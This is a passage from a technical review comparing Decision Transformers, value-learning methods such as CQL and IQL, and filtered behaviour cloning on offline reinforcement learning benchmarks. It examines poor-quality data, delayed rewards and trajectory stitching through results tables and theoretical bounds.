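| Medium | 63.7 | 62.6 | 67.1 | 43.9 | 53.9 |
| Medium-replay | 65.2 | 64.1 | 78.4 | 49.0 | 14.6 |
| Medium-expert | 103.6 | 103.2 | 105.4 | 29.4 | 47.7 |
| Average | 77.5 | 76.6 | 83.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |

The Decision Transformer's average fell by less than a point, while CQL's fell by half. The delay can't affect behaviour cloning.

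When the whole reward comes at the end, every step in a trajectory has the same return-to-go, the trajectory's total return. The Decision Transformer therefore did almost as well with one fixed label per trajectory as with a running count of the reward still to come. This fits the idea that the return mainly labels the trajectory's quality.

The delayed-reward test is harder to interpret as evidence against value learning. Its final reward depends on everything that happened earlier, but CQL's estimates depend only on the current state and action. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that such a reward may violate an assumption behind value learning. CQL outscored the Decision Transformer on a maze task whose sparse rewards do satisfy the assumption.

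Part of the difference could also come from the discount factor rather than from bootstrapping itself. Bhargava and colleagues list a value of 0.99 for CQL, and a run can last 1,000 steps. At that length, a final reward of 3,600 is worth only about 0.16 at the first step, which leaves CQL very little to learn from. The Decision Transformer doesn't discount rewards.

CQL's results also differ greatly between the two studies. On Hopper's delayed medium-replay data, it scored 2.0 in Chen and colleagues' experiment and 83.1 in Bhargava and colleagues', slightly above the Decision Transformer's 82.2. Its scores varied widely between training runs, but delayed rewards evidently don't always make it fail.

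Robomimic's machine-generated data contain poor behaviour and come with either dense or sparse rewards. The Decision Transformer succeeded 89.6 per cent of the time with dense rewards and 88.2 per cent with sparse ones, its most impressive result on poor data. Behaviour cloning succeeded 57.2 per cent of the time, and CQL 35.2 per cent with dense rewards and 30 per cent with sparse ones. Slow bootstrapping can't fully explain the Decision Transformer's lead, though, because CQL succeeded only 2 per cent of the time on the Can task even with dense rewards.

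Caunhye and Jeewa (2025), in *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran a similar comparison on Ant, a D4RL task with a four-legged robot. They also included Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), which avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the data. They concluded that the Decision Transformer was less sensitive than the other methods to how often rewards arrive. These are their scores, averaged over four training runs:

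| Data | Decision Transformer, dense | Decision Transformer, sparse | CQL, dense | CQL, sparse | IQL, dense | IQL, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 88.0 | 87.9 | 99.5 | 91.6 | 95.5 | 84.5 |
| Medium-replay | 88.1 | 66.3 | 93.0 | 72.0 | 97.5 | 42.1 |
| Medium-expert | 90.2 | 120.6 | 107.0 | 103.4 | 124.2 | 86.0 |
| Expert | 122.5 | 119.3 | 122.0 | 120.5 | 125.2 | 120.6 |

The table only partly supports their conclusion. The Decision Transformer's overall average hardly changed, but only because a 22-point loss on the medium-replay data offset a 30-point gain on the medium-expert data. Ignoring direction, its score changed by an average of 13.9 points per dataset, compared with 27.3 for IQL and 8.5 for CQL, which was the least sensitive by this measure. The Decision Transformer did have the smallest spread between training runs on most datasets.

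Caunhye and Jeewa's sparse reward also differs from a delayed one because it marks the good data, giving 1 to the top quarter of trajectories and 0 to the rest. With a target return of 1, an ideal return-conditioned policy would imitate that top quarter. In the medium-expert data, the top quarter should consist largely of expert trajectories, which could explain why the Decision Transformer did so much better with less detailed rewards. In the medium-replay data, even the top quarter is mediocre, and the reward no longer distinguishes the best trajectories in that quarter from the others.

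### Human demonstrations and longer tasks

Poor data can also consist of slow or clumsy successes. Bhargava and colleagues tested this with Robomimic's human demonstrations, grouping the multi-human data by the operators' skill. The table gives the average success rates over three tasks, Lift, Can and Square, as percentages:

| Demonstrations | Average length in steps | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
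|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proficient operator | 105 | 83.1 | 45.6 | 91.3 |
| Better operators | 133 | 53.5 | 36.5 | 80.2 |
| Better and middling | 156 | 65.3 | 39.3 | 82.2 |
| Better, middling and worse | 194 | 72.2 | 26.5 | 79.6 |
| Worse operators only | 269 | 52.4 | 5.8 | 59.5 |

Behaviour cloning had the highest average for every group. The labelling argument can explain why the Decision Transformer lost its advantage. Clumsy and neat successes earn the same reward here, so the return-to-go does not distinguish between them. Bhargava and colleagues add that these datasets may be good enough for simple imitation but too small for a transformer.

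When data from weaker operators were added to data from better ones, the Decision Transformer's success rate rose from 53.5 to 72.2 per cent, mostly because of a large improvement on the Can task. The labelling argument can't explain this rise, because the returns could not show which data were worse. The most likely reason is that the model needed more examples of any kind, which could also account for some of its steady improvement on the D4RL data.

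Bhargava and colleagues also compared tasks of different lengths, using the proficient operator's demonstrations. All three methods succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on Lift, the shortest task. On Square, which takes about three times as many steps, behaviour cloning succeeded 78.7 per cent of the time, the Decision Transformer 53.3 per cent and CQL 5.3 per cent. On Transport, the longest task, the rates were 29.3, 1.3 and 0 per cent. CQL's success rate fell fastest, as expected from the bootstrapping argument, but the tasks differ in difficulty as well as length.

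When Bhargava and colleagues added an equal amount of random behaviour to these demonstrations, the Decision Transformer did best, behaviour cloning did poorly, and CQL improved on its earlier results. The random trajectories mostly fail, so their returns distinguish them from the human successes. This result fits the labelling argument better than any other in the study, because the Decision Transformer overtook behaviour cloning once the returns became informative. A filter that discarded the failures could have used the same information, but the study did not include one.

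### Whether returns-to-go are the cause

There is reasonably good evidence that the Decision Transformer's score held steady on the D4RL locomotion tasks as worse trajectories were added. It is more doubtful that this makes it the better method for poor data. With all the data and the original rewards, CQL had a higher average than the Decision Transformer on all three kinds of D4RL data, and its largest lead was on medium-replay, where behaviour is worst. CQL also scored higher on all three datasets that Bhargava and colleagues created for Humanoid, a simulated body with 376 numbers in its state. In their summary, they rate the two methods as equally robust to the worst trajectories and to random data.

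The Decision Transformer led CQL on poor data in the 2021 results, but that lead seems to have come mostly from CQL's low published scores on the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d. When Bhargava and colleagues ran CQL themselves, it scored 101.3 on Hopper, more than double the earlier figure, and 87.9 on Walker2d, more than triple.

Bhargava and colleagues' explanation is that returns-to-go cope better with variance in rewards, but their experiments did not isolate this variance. The experiments changed which trajectories the data contained, or when the reward arrived. A direct test would keep the states and actions fixed and add random noise to the rewards.

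There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the explanation if "variance" means noise. Suppose each reward contains independent noise with variance σ². The noise in a return-to-go that sums *H* rewards then has variance *H*σ², while a bootstrapped target includes the noise of only one new reward, plus any error in the next estimate. Returns-to-go avoid the errors that bootstrapping passes along, but they accumulate more noise. The explanation is more plausible if "variance" means differences in quality between trajectories, which returns-to-go reflect.

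The three methods differ in several other ways that could affect the results. In the D4RL experiments, the Decision Transformer has about 730,000 parameters and receives the last 20 steps. CQL and behaviour cloning use simpler networks that receive only the current state, with about 1.1 million and 77,000 parameters respectively. The extra history probably isn't the reason for the Decision Transformer's stability, since Bhargava and colleagues found that a longer context did not help on D4RL, but the type of network, its size or the training method could be. Comparing the Decision Transformer with CQL also can't show whether the benefit comes from adding returns or from avoiding bootstrapping, because the Decision Transformer does both.

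Bhargava and colleagues tested the role of returns more directly by removing them while keeping the transformer. On Robomimic, this hurt performance on the machine-generated data but made little difference on the human demonstrations. They did not report the same test on the D4RL data, where they had seen the steady improvement. On the D4RL tasks, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, found that return-conditioned policies often fail to match the requested return, and that on HalfCheetah they barely respond to it.

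## The case that selecting good trajectories is enough

Filtered behaviour cloning uses returns only before training, to choose which trajectories to imitate. If the Decision Transformer tolerates poor data only because returns separate good trajectories from bad, this simpler method should tolerate poor data equally well.

### Percentage behaviour cloning

To test this, Chen and colleagues ordered the data by trajectory return and cloned the behaviour in the top 10, 25 or 40 per cent of the time steps. The scores are normalised as before.

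| Data | Decision Transformer | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, average of three tasks | 61.4 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 61.4 |
| Medium-replay, HalfCheetah | 36.6 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 4.3 |
| Medium-replay, Hopper | 82.7 | 70.6 | 58.6 | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| Medium-replay, Walker2d | 66.6 | 70.4 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 36.9 |
| Atari, Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
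| Atari, Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |

Across the six D4RL datasets, the Decision Transformer averages 61.7 and the top-10% clone averages 61.6. Filtering makes little difference on the medium data, where the trajectories are similar, but on the medium-replay data it raises the clone's average from 22.9 to 60.6. Chen and colleagues concluded that the Decision Transformer can "hone in on a particular subset" after training on the whole dataset.

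On Atari, the clone got better as the filter was loosened, and it did best with no filter. Keeping only the top 10 per cent of the sample left it just 50,000 steps per game to learn to play from images. The Atari clone was the same transformer with the returns removed, so the last column shows what the returns added. That gain is uncertain because there were only three training runs and their scores varied widely, but the tight filter clearly failed.

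Filtering can work with very few trajectories if the task is simple. In the smaller Key-to-Door dataset, about 31 trajectories succeeded, and cloning them gave a success rate of 69.9 per cent, close to the Decision Transformer's.

### Why the two methods resemble each other

In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) explain the resemblance with a thought experiment. Without returns, a Decision Transformer would learn roughly the same policy as ordinary behavior cloning, provided the current state contains everything relevant. If the reward only records success or failure, adding the return only identifies which trajectories were good, so the result should be close to behavior cloning on the good trajectories.

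The mathematics supports them. Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out the policy that a perfect learner would get from filtered data:

$$\pi_\rho(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \ge g_\rho \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \ge g_\rho \mid s)}$$

Here ρ is the fraction of trajectories kept and *g*<sub>ρ</sub> is the lowest return among them. This is the formula for a return-conditioned policy, except that the return must be at least *g*<sub>ρ</sub> instead of exactly equal to a target. If the only possible returns are 0 and 1, cloning only the successes gives the same policy as conditioning on a return of 1. The delivery robot succeeded in 200 of its 1,000 runs, and it went left in 80 of those 200. A policy cloned from the successful runs goes left 40 per cent of the time, as the return-conditioned policy did.

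The two methods differ when returns take many values. A target return can then specify the best behaviour in the data, while a top-10% clone imitates a mixture of everything above its cut-off. A filter also keeps or discards each trajectory as a whole. It would discard a random walk that wandered for seven steps and then took the shortest route to the goal in two, although the return-to-go identifies those last two steps as good.

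This finer grading seems to help little on the locomotion tasks, since the Decision Transformer's average score hardly changed when Bhargava and colleagues delayed the rewards.

### A small network in place of the transformer

In *RvS*, short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) kept the conditioning and dropped the transformer. Their network has two hidden layers of 1,024 units and receives only the current state and a description of the desired outcome. In one version, the outcome is the average reward per step over the rest of the run:

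$$\omega_t = \frac{1}{H-t+1}\sum_{t'=t}^{H} r_{t'}$$

*H* is the maximum length of a run, and a run that ends early counts as earning zero reward for the remaining steps. In the other version, the outcome is a goal, such as a location to reach.

Emmons and colleagues also tuned a plain clone and a top-10% clone with similar care. These are the averages over the three locomotion tasks. The Decision Transformer's scores come from Chen and colleagues, except on the *random* data, which were collected with a policy that acts at random.

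| Data | Behaviour cloning | Filtered cloning | Decision Transformer | Small network with returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Medium | 56.9 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| Medium-replay | 26.9 | 59.7 | 62.0 | 57.4 |
| Medium-expert | 71.7 | 104.3 | 100.8 | 100.0 |
| Average | 39.6 | 56.2 | 57.0 | 54.7 |

The three methods that use returns score within 2.3 points of one another, and all score far above plain cloning. The transformer and its memory of past steps therefore contribute little here. All three methods do poorly on the random data, where even the best tenth of the trajectories is bad.

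Network size, dropout (switching off random units during training to prevent overfitting) and the choice of outcome did matter. Larger networks did better on some tasks, which Emmons and colleagues attribute to the need to represent a range of policies, from terrible to excellent. Prediction error on held-out data was a poor guide to these choices. On a kitchen task with a robot arm, settings with nearly identical errors differed in return by a factor of up to 1.4.

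Emmons and colleagues also varied the target return on the medium-expert data for Walker2d. This data came from a mediocre policy and an expert, and the trained policy performed like one or the other, never in between. A target of 100 produced a score of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. They describe the network as mimicking a subset of the demonstrations without explicit filtering.

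Explicitly filtering for good trajectories sometimes works better than conditioning on returns. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot earns a reward of 1 if it reaches a goal in a maze. On the four datasets from the larger mazes, a policy cloned from the successful trajectories averaged 35.4, the small network conditioned on returns averaged 4.9, and the Decision Transformer averaged 0.5. All three had the same information about which trajectories succeeded. One possible reason for the gap is that successes were rare, so a network could reduce its training error almost as much by ignoring the return. The Decision Transformer also ran with its default settings, which may not have suited the task. Giving the small network the goal's location instead of a return raised its average to 48.7.

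Rawat reads these results as evidence that the conditioning matters and the transformer does not. In Rawat's own simulation, a shop sets prices for perishable stock under random demand. The small network earned 97.0 per cent of the best possible return, the Decision Transformer 96.3 per cent and a plain clone 96.8 per cent. When the recorded prices were almost random, both return-conditioned methods fell to 86 per cent while the clone stayed above 95, because the most common price in each situation was still a good one. Rawat did not test a filter, and random demand is a difficulty the locomotion tasks lack.

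### Filtering against the Decision Transformer

Omori and colleagues designed their experiments to answer Bhargava and colleagues, who had recommended the Decision Transformer for sparse rewards and low-quality data without comparing it with a fixed filter. Omori and colleagues used the same settings and delayed-reward versions of the D4RL data. Their filter kept the top 10 per cent of trajectories, and they also trained a Decision Transformer on this filtered data. The table gives the average and standard deviation over five training runs.

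| Data | Task | Decision Transformer | Filtered cloning | Decision Transformer on filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | HalfCheetah | 42.7 ± 1.1 | 43.5 ± 1.4 | 42.2 ± 2.0 |
| Medium | Hopper | 73.4 ± 11.9 | 61.1 ± 10.1 | 63.2 ± 12.3 |
| Medium | Walker2d | 73.3 ± 11.7 | 77.7 ± 9.6 | 75.2 ± 13.6 |
| Medium-replay | HalfCheetah | 39.5 ± 2.4 | 41.8 ± 2.4 | 33.7 ± 7.8 |
| Medium-replay | Hopper | 71.6 ± 10.2 | 93.5 ± 8.1 | 82.7 ± 13.3 |
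| Medium-replay | Walker2d | 65.2 ± 14.3 | 72.7 ± 19.5 | 65.1 ± 17.6 |
| Medium-expert | HalfCheetah | 93.7 ± 1.0 | 93.0 ± 1.0 | 78.2 ± 20.4 |
| Medium-expert | Hopper | 111.4 ± 1.0 | 111.5 ± 0.8 | 106.5 ± 13.3 |
| Medium-expert | Walker2d | 107.9 ± 1.0 | 109.2 ± 0.3 | 109.2 ± 0.5 |
| Average | | 75.4 | 78.2 | 72.9 |

Filtered cloning beat the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine datasets, but most of the gaps are no larger than the spread between runs. Its average lead is 2.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.8 points if the runs are independent, so the lead could plausibly be due to chance. Hopper's medium-replay dataset accounts for 86 per cent of the lead, which averages only 0.4 points over the other eight datasets.

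The gap on that Hopper dataset is too large to dismiss as noise within the experiment. However, Bhargava and colleagues' Decision Transformer had scored 82.2 there, about ten points more than Omori and colleagues' rerun. Compared with Bhargava and colleagues' figures, filtered cloning scores higher on eight of the nine datasets, and its average over all nine is 1.6 points higher. The results are best read as a tie, with a slight advantage for filtered cloning.

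Even when the two methods perform equally well, filtering uses fewer resources. Omori and colleagues report that the Decision Transformer had about a million parameters and took three times as long to train as the behaviour-cloning model, which had about half as many parameters and used a tenth of the trajectories.

The filter's advantage over plain cloning is harder to measure from this study. The plain clone's average of 38.7 matches Bhargava and colleagues' figure, which came from a network with 77,000 parameters. Some of the filtered clone's improvement to 78.2 may therefore come from its larger network. Emmons and colleagues tuned both clones, and on the same nine datasets their filter raised the average from 51.8 to 74.0.

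Omori and colleagues also used Robomimic's machine-generated data with sparse rewards. Only 244 of the 1,500 Lift trajectories and 716 of the 3,900 Can trajectories succeed, and the filter kept just those. Filtered cloning succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts on average, the Decision Transformer in 86 per cent and plain cloning in 45 per cent. With 50 attempts per evaluation, the gap of three percentage points between the first two is one or two attempts. Bhargava and colleagues report two averages for the Decision Transformer on these data, 88.2 per cent in their main results and 94.4 per cent in the experiment where they removed the returns, so repeating the experiment can change the result by more than that gap.

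In that experiment, the transformer succeeded 94.4 per cent of the time when conditioned on returns, and the same transformer succeeded 63.3 per cent of the time without them. Returns clearly help on these data, but Omori and colleagues' filter gave an ordinary network a similar benefit.

Omori and colleagues did not test dense rewards, although they argue from earlier work that the Decision Transformer is not preferable there either. Their filter's D4RL result still applies to dense rewards, because delaying the reward doesn't change a trajectory's total return. The filter would keep the same trajectories, and the clone would learn the same policy. Its score of 78.2 can therefore be compared with the Decision Transformer's 77.5 with the original rewards in Bhargava and colleagues' study. The two methods again tie, although a comparison within one study would be more reliable. Omori and colleagues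 limit their conclusion to robotic tasks in which the policy receives measurements instead of images, so it does not cover the Atari games, where filtering failed.

### What poor trajectories can add

In Omori and colleagues' D4RL experiments, a Decision Transformer trained only on the best trajectories did slightly worse than one trained on all of them, averaging 72.9 against 75.4. If selection were all that mattered, the two models should have done equally well. The researchers take this as a sign that the Decision Transformer can also learn from low-quality trajectories.

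The 2.5-point difference is weak evidence because it is about as large as its standard error, and more than half of it comes from the medium-expert data for HalfCheetah, where the filtered version's scores varied greatly between runs. On the medium-replay data, which contain the worst behaviour, the filtered version averaged 60.5 and the ordinary one 58.8. On Robomimic, filtering raised the Decision Transformer's success rate from 0.86 to 0.91.

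The 10 per cent cut-off may also have been too strict for the Decision Transformer, which needed about the best 20 per cent of trajectories in Bhargava and colleagues' dense-reward experiments. Its performance may have suffered from the loss of the fairly good trajectories just below the cut-off, not the poor ones.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a theoretical argument for training on all the trajectories. Filtering leaves only a fraction ρ of the *N* trajectories, whereas a return-conditioned policy trains on all *N* and may apply what it learns from low returns to high ones. For example, a robot arm that drops a can may first have reached for it correctly. They expect conditioning to do better when poor trajectories still contain useful information about how to act. However, it may also need a larger network, which would cancel some of the benefit. Emmons and colleagues' results on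 network size support this concern.

Their error bounds don't settle which effect is larger. Leaving aside the length of the task, the complexity of the network and the mismatch between the states in the data and those the policy visits, the part of each bound that depends on the amount of data behaves like this:

$$\text{filtering: } \left(\frac{1}{\rho N}\right)^{1/4} \qquad\qquad \text{conditioning: } \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{1}{N}\right)^{1/4}$$

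Here α is the return coverage. If ρ and α are both 0.1, filtering multiplies the bound by about 1.8 and conditioning multiplies it by 10. Both factors are worst cases. The factor of 10 allows for all of the network's errors falling on the rare high returns, so a network that generalises well across returns could do much better.

The practical evidence for generalisation is strongest where good data are scarce, as on Atari. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also found that return-conditioned policies outperformed cloning when trained on 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand turning a pen. However, their filters kept 2 or 10 per cent of the trajectories, at most two or three demonstrations, and a looser filter might have closed the gap.

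Filtering can also discard good data. In one of Emmons and colleagues' kitchen datasets, every demonstration completes all the tasks, so there is little to select. Keeping the top 10 per cent cut the clone's score from 65.0 to 4.0. In another dataset, only some demonstrations complete the required tasks in order, and the same filter raised the score from 38.0 to 66.0.

### Choosing the cut-off

A fixed percentage stops working as poor data accumulate. In the earlier example with 1,000 trajectories, the top 10 per cent contains 20 good trajectories and 80 poor ones, so the filtered clone does no better than an unfiltered clone of the original 100. The filter would have to keep only the top 2 per cent to select just the good trajectories.

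This objection applies to filters that keep a fixed percentage of trajectories, not to filtering in general. A rule that keeps every trajectory with a return of at least 10 selects the same 20 no matter how many poor ones are added. Omori and colleagues' Robomimic filter works this way, because it keeps all the successful trajectories and no others.

Percentage cloning still requires someone to choose the percentage, which Chen and colleagues call unrealistic because the best value can only be found by running the policies in the environment. On Hopper's medium-replay data, training on the top 40 per cent of the data instead of the top 10 per cent cut the score from 70.6 to 31.0. The Decision Transformer's target return poses much the same problem. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target for every task, using values from 40 to 110, and describe choosing it without access to the environment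 as an open problem. However, a user can try many targets on one trained Decision Transformer, whereas each new percentage requires training another clone.

### An experiment that would separate the two views

An experiment could settle this by holding the good trajectories fixed and adding poor ones in stages, for instance 20 good trajectories with 0, 80, 980 and then 9,980 poor ones. One policy would clone only the good trajectories, so its training data would never change. A second policy, with the same type and size of network, would train on all the trajectories and be conditioned on returns. If the second policy began to outperform the first as poor data was added, it would be learning something that filtering cannot provide. If the two performed equally well, conditioning on returns would achieve no more than selection, and if the second did worse, filtering would be the more robust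 method.

Even if the return-conditioned policy beat one trained only on good trajectories, that would not prove that returns were responsible. The network might have learned from the poor trajectories how to interpret images or coordinate a body. To check, a third policy could train on all the trajectories without returns and then continue training on the good ones alone. The gain could be attributed to returns-to-go only if the return-conditioned policy beat this third policy too.

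Another version could replace each return with a label that marks the trajectory as good or poor. If selecting good trajectories is enough, this change should not reduce performance. The label should depend on a fixed return threshold, because adding poor trajectories to the data would change the meaning of a label based on a percentage.

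## The case that value learning makes better use of poor data

A return-to-go is the total reward from one point in a trajectory to its end, so it reflects only what happened in that trajectory. Value learning works one step at a time and combines what it learns about each state from every trajectory that passed through it. Its defenders argue that it can therefore build good behaviour from parts of trajectories that are all poor, which is known as stitching, whereas a return-conditioned policy can't, in general, do better than the best trajectory in its data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this weakness at stitching the Decision Transformer's "central limitation".

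### A task that needs stitching

Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deterministic two-step task that has three states, here called X, Y and Z. Some recorded runs start at Y, move to Z and take the good action there, which earns 1. The other runs start at X. Half of them move to Z but always take the bad action there, so no run from X earns anything.

A new run starts at X. The best plan is to move to Z and take the good action. No recorded run does both, although each step appears in the data.

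Value learning finds this plan in two passes. The first pass sets the estimate for the good action at Z to 1, and the second copies that 1 back to the move from X to Z. This works even though the two pieces of information came from different runs.

A return-conditioned policy with a target of 1 has no examples to follow at X, because no run from there earned 1. With a target of 0, it moves to Z half the time, but its target is still 0 when it arrives, so it takes the bad action. It could succeed only if someone raised the target to 1 at Z, and then only in half of its runs. Even that might not work for a Decision Transformer, because it also conditions on the history, and every recorded run that reached Z from X took the bad action.

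Zhou and colleagues proved more generally that for any return-conditioned method that uses only the current state, there is a deterministic task on which the policy falls at least 0.5 short of the best return, even though the data include every action in every state. The method trains on separate examples of a state, an action and a return-to-go, which don't show the reward for each step. Two tasks with different rewards can produce identical training examples, so the method must fail on at least one of them. Their proof for Decision Transformers with longer histories also needs an assumption about how the network responds to histories absent from the training data.

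Real networks sometimes do better than these examples suggest. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez, 2022) tested the Decision Transformer on a six-by-six grid where each step subtracts 10 from the return and reaching the goal adds 100. The training data was 100 random runs, none with a return above −10. The Decision Transformer averaged 15.9, CQL averaged 40.0, and the best possible return was 50. Yamagata and colleagues count this as a failure for the Decision Transformer, but it still scored higher than every run in its data. Both averages are somewhat inflated because they use the best score each policy reached at any point in training.

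### What return conditioning guarantees

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a bound on how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of its target, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_1}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

Here *f*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) is the target return in the starting state, *J*(π<sub>*f*</sub>) is the average return that the policy earns with that target, and *H* is the number of steps. Each reward lies between 0 and 1. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

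- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the behaviour policy has a probability of at least α of earning exactly the target return.
- **Near-determinism.** In any state and for any action, the probability that the reward or the next state differs from its usual value is at most ε.
- **Consistency.** The target falls by the amount of each reward received, as it does in the Decision Transformer.

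Suppose a task has 20 steps, a maximum return of 20, and one trajectory in ten that earns the target. If ε is 0.0001, the policy falls at most 0.48 short of the target. If ε is 0.01, the bound is 48, which exceeds the maximum return and so guarantees nothing.

If ε is zero and the data contain the target return, the shortfall is also zero. In the three-state task, no run from X earned a return of 1, so α is zero for a target of 1 and the theorem doesn't apply.

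A second theorem covers the errors of a real network trained on limited data:

$$J(\pi_f) - J(\hat\pi_f) \;\le\; \frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2L}$$

The left side is the return lost because the trained policy π̂<sub>*f*</sub> differs from the ideal one. *L* is the network's average error in predicting action probabilities across the states and returns in the data. *C* limits how much more often the ideal policy visits any state than the behaviour policy did. Return coverage must now hold in every state, for the target that applies there.

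The bound is very loose. With *C* equal to 1, α equal to 0.1 and 20 steps, *L* would have to be below about 0.00000003 to guarantee a loss of less than 1. The bound is useful mainly for showing that rare returns magnify errors.

### When good trajectories are vanishingly rare

Return coverage can shrink exponentially as tasks get longer, even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with a task that starts with a choice between two states. In each state, one action earns a reward and can be repeated until the run ends, while the other stops all further rewards. The reward is 1 in the better state and 0.5 in the worse one. The behaviour policy chooses each state equally often, but it takes the rewarding action only 10 per cent of the time in the better state, compared with 50 per cent in the worse one.

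Suppose the task lasts 20 steps and the target return is 5. Earning that return from the better state takes five rewarding actions in a row, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance. From the worse state it takes ten in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Most trajectories that return 5 therefore went through the worse state, and a policy conditioned on 5 will usually choose that state. The same is true of other whole-number targets below 10.

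Only a target return above 10 reliably identifies the better state, because the worse one can't produce that much. But a return above 10 takes more than ten rewarding actions in a row, each with a 10 per cent chance, so fewer than one trajectory in ten billion would reach it. For a task of *H* steps, the number of trajectories needed grows like 10<sup>*H*/2</sup>. Doubling the task to 40 steps raises it from ten billion to a hundred billion billion.

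A value learner needs only a few examples of each action. About one trajectory in 20 includes the rewarding action in the better state, so 100 trajectories would contain about five examples. Because the state is the same after each rewarding action, repeated passes over the data raise the value estimate in the better state to 1, then 2, then 3, while the estimate in the worse state rises half as fast. The learner soon favors the better state, although the data probably contain no trajectory that did well there.

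Filtering doesn't solve the problem either. By the same arithmetic, about four fifths of the top 10 per cent of trajectories went through the worse state. Competing with the best policy would also require keeping only an exponentially small share of the data.

The example is extreme because the behaviour policy is worst at what earns the most reward, but it shows that poor trajectories can contain everything needed for excellent behaviour even when their returns do not reflect this.

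### What value learning requires

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare their results with an existing bound for a value-learning algorithm. That bound requires only that the data cover the states and actions the best policy would use. It does not require a target return, return coverage or a nearly deterministic environment.

Instead, value learning requires Bellman completeness: the network must be able to represent the result of every round of bootstrapping. The formal definition that Zhou and colleagues use is

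$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal F}\;\min_{Q' \in \mathcal F}\;\lVert Q' - \mathcal{B}Q \rVert = 0$$

𝓕 is the set of estimates that the network can represent, and 𝓑*Q* is the result of applying one round of bootstrapping to the estimates *Q*. For every *Q* in 𝓕, 𝓑*Q* must also be in 𝓕. Otherwise, each round introduces a new error.

A bigger network doesn't necessarily help. It can fit fixed targets more closely, as in supervised learning, but in value learning it can also represent more sets of estimates, and each set creates a new target that the network has to be able to represent.

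Value learning's theoretical advantage in data is also uncertain. Its best bound shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories, but applies to an algorithm that nobody can run efficiently. The bound for a practical version shrinks with the fifth root, compared with the fourth root for return conditioning. Halving this part of the bound would therefore take 32 times as much data for practical value learning and 16 times as much for return conditioning. Tighter bounds may be possible for either method.

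### The same trajectories with different rewards

To test whether return coverage matters in practice, Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded 100 random walks of 400 steps by a point moving on a plane. The walks drifted towards the top right, and the goal was a region in the centre. They then assigned rewards in three ways:

| Reward | How it works | Return-conditioned policies |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 at the goal, falling gradually with distance | Did well, but not as well as Implicit Q-Learning |
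| Sparse | 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | Struggled |
| "Ring of fire" | 1 at the goal, −1 in a ring around it, 0 elsewhere | Never learned to earn a positive return |

The ring is larger than the goal, so a random walk that reached the goal probably spent longer in the ring and ended with a negative return. Almost no trajectory had a return worth conditioning on, although many of the steps towards the goal were useful.

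The recorded behaviour was equally poor in all three cases, so the differences came from the rewards. A return-conditioned policy can still work when the recorded behaviour is poor, if the returns distinguish better trajectories from worse ones. This may be why the Decision Transformer does well on the D4RL locomotion tasks, where every step earns a reward that rises gradually as the running improves.

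Among the value-learning methods, Implicit Q-Learning did well, but TD3+BC, a simpler method that also uses behaviour cloning, sometimes became unstable because the walks covered only part of the plane.

Two further experiments added a wall and tested stitching directly. In the easier one, some trajectories went up from the starting area without reaching the goal, and others went from the left side to the goal. Emmons and colleagues' small return-conditioned network did almost as well as value learning, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. The small network's only information about the trajectory was the current state, so it could follow the first group upwards and then switch to the second. The Decision Transformer was also given the earlier part of its path, and it kept going up.

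In the harder version, a third group of trajectories went right from the starting area. The small network now failed too and did no better than filtered cloning. Brandfonbrener and colleagues concluded that it had succeeded earlier by imitating the usual behaviour, which happened to lead to the right place, and not because of the target return. TD3+BC also struggled in this version.

### Mazes and human demonstrations

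Benchmark mazes often require stitching, because the recorded routes run between many different places and few lead from the start to the goal. In tests by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, Implicit Q-Learning and TD3+BC beat both return conditioning and cloning on most D4RL datasets. The gaps were widest on AntMaze, where return conditioning could fail badly in the larger mazes.

Bhargava and colleagues also found an advantage for CQL in mazes, which they attribute to stitching. Maze2D is a simpler D4RL task in which a ball has to reach a fixed goal. The table also includes the pen-turning task:

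| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, dense rewards | 27.9 | 49.6 | – |
| Maze2D, sparse rewards | 6.7 | 19.9 | – |
| AntMaze, smallest maze | 66.7 | 71.3 | 15.4 |
| Pen, human demonstrations | 78.4 | 72.5 | 85.7 |

In Maze2D, CQL led by about 22 points with dense rewards and 13 with sparse ones. The gap in the smallest AntMaze maze is within the spread between training runs, so it would be hard to learn much about stitching from that maze alone.

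Yamagata and colleagues tested more of the Maze2D tasks. Across three mazes with walls, CQL averaged 61.7 with sparse rewards and 80.3 with dense ones, compared with 10.3 and 23.7 for the Decision Transformer. In an open area, where there was little to stitch, CQL scored 228.2 and 302.7, and the Decision Transformer scored 198.4 and 347.5. The two methods were roughly level there, which supports the view that the need for stitching caused the gap in the mazes.

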